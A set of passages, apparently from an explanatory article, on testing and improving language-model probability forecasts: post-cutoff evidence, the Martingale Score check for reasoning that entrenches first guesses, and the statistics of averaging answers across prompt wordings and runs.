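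A model that doesn't change its probability estimate after reading a document may be right. If its training data already included the debt figure in the document, the document adds no new information. Evidence from after the training cutoff makes a fairer test.

*Martingale Score* (2025) examines a related fault, in which reasoning entrenches a model's initial opinion. The tests use questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and disputes from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is the current one, and a rational forecaster's estimates should behave that way. If low estimates predictably fall during reasoning and high ones predictably rise, the reasoning is reinforcing the model's first guess. But an estimate that never changes is also a martingale, so the test with relevant evidence is still needed.

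### What averaging over prompts repairs

Suppose someone averages the log-odds from k wordings with m runs each. If the wordings are a fair sample of the ways one might ask, the variance of the average is

σ²(between wordings)/k + σ²(between runs)/(km)

By the audit's figures, 100 runs of one wording leave a standard deviation of 0.40, or a factor of 1.5 in the odds. Spreading the 100 runs over four wordings halves it to 0.20, a factor of 1.2. Once the noise is known, someone with a fixed budget should add wordings before adding repetitions.

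The average depends on which wordings are included. Averaging all four gives 4.8%, but leaving out the one about people's fears gives 3.9%. An average gives the answer to a loaded question as much weight as any other, so it is better to drop wordings that fail the paraphrase test for an obvious reason than to hope that others will balance them.

The method of averaging also matters for rare events. If four runs answer 1% and the fifth answers 20%, the ordinary mean is 4.8%, while averaging in log-odds gives 1.9%. Murphy found log-odds averaging slightly more accurate on ForecastBench, but few of the events in those questions are likely to be as improbable as a collapse. His agent also can't submit a forecast below 2%, which is a sensible limit for ordinary questions but would rule out an answer of 0.3%.

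Averaging can also dilute good reasoning. In the WorldAtlas example, the mean of 57% was worse than the 28% from the one run whose reasoning covered the map images. In preliminary tests, Murphy gave the reasoning from all the runs to another model to combine, and that model did worse than a simple mean. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained did better than averaging, perhaps because of the training or because it could compare related questions.

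Averaging across prompts does not remove an error that all the prompts share. If the model has learned from too many predictions of collapse, or starts from the base rate of a milder event, its answers to every wording will contain the same error, and averaging them will only make the result look more precise.
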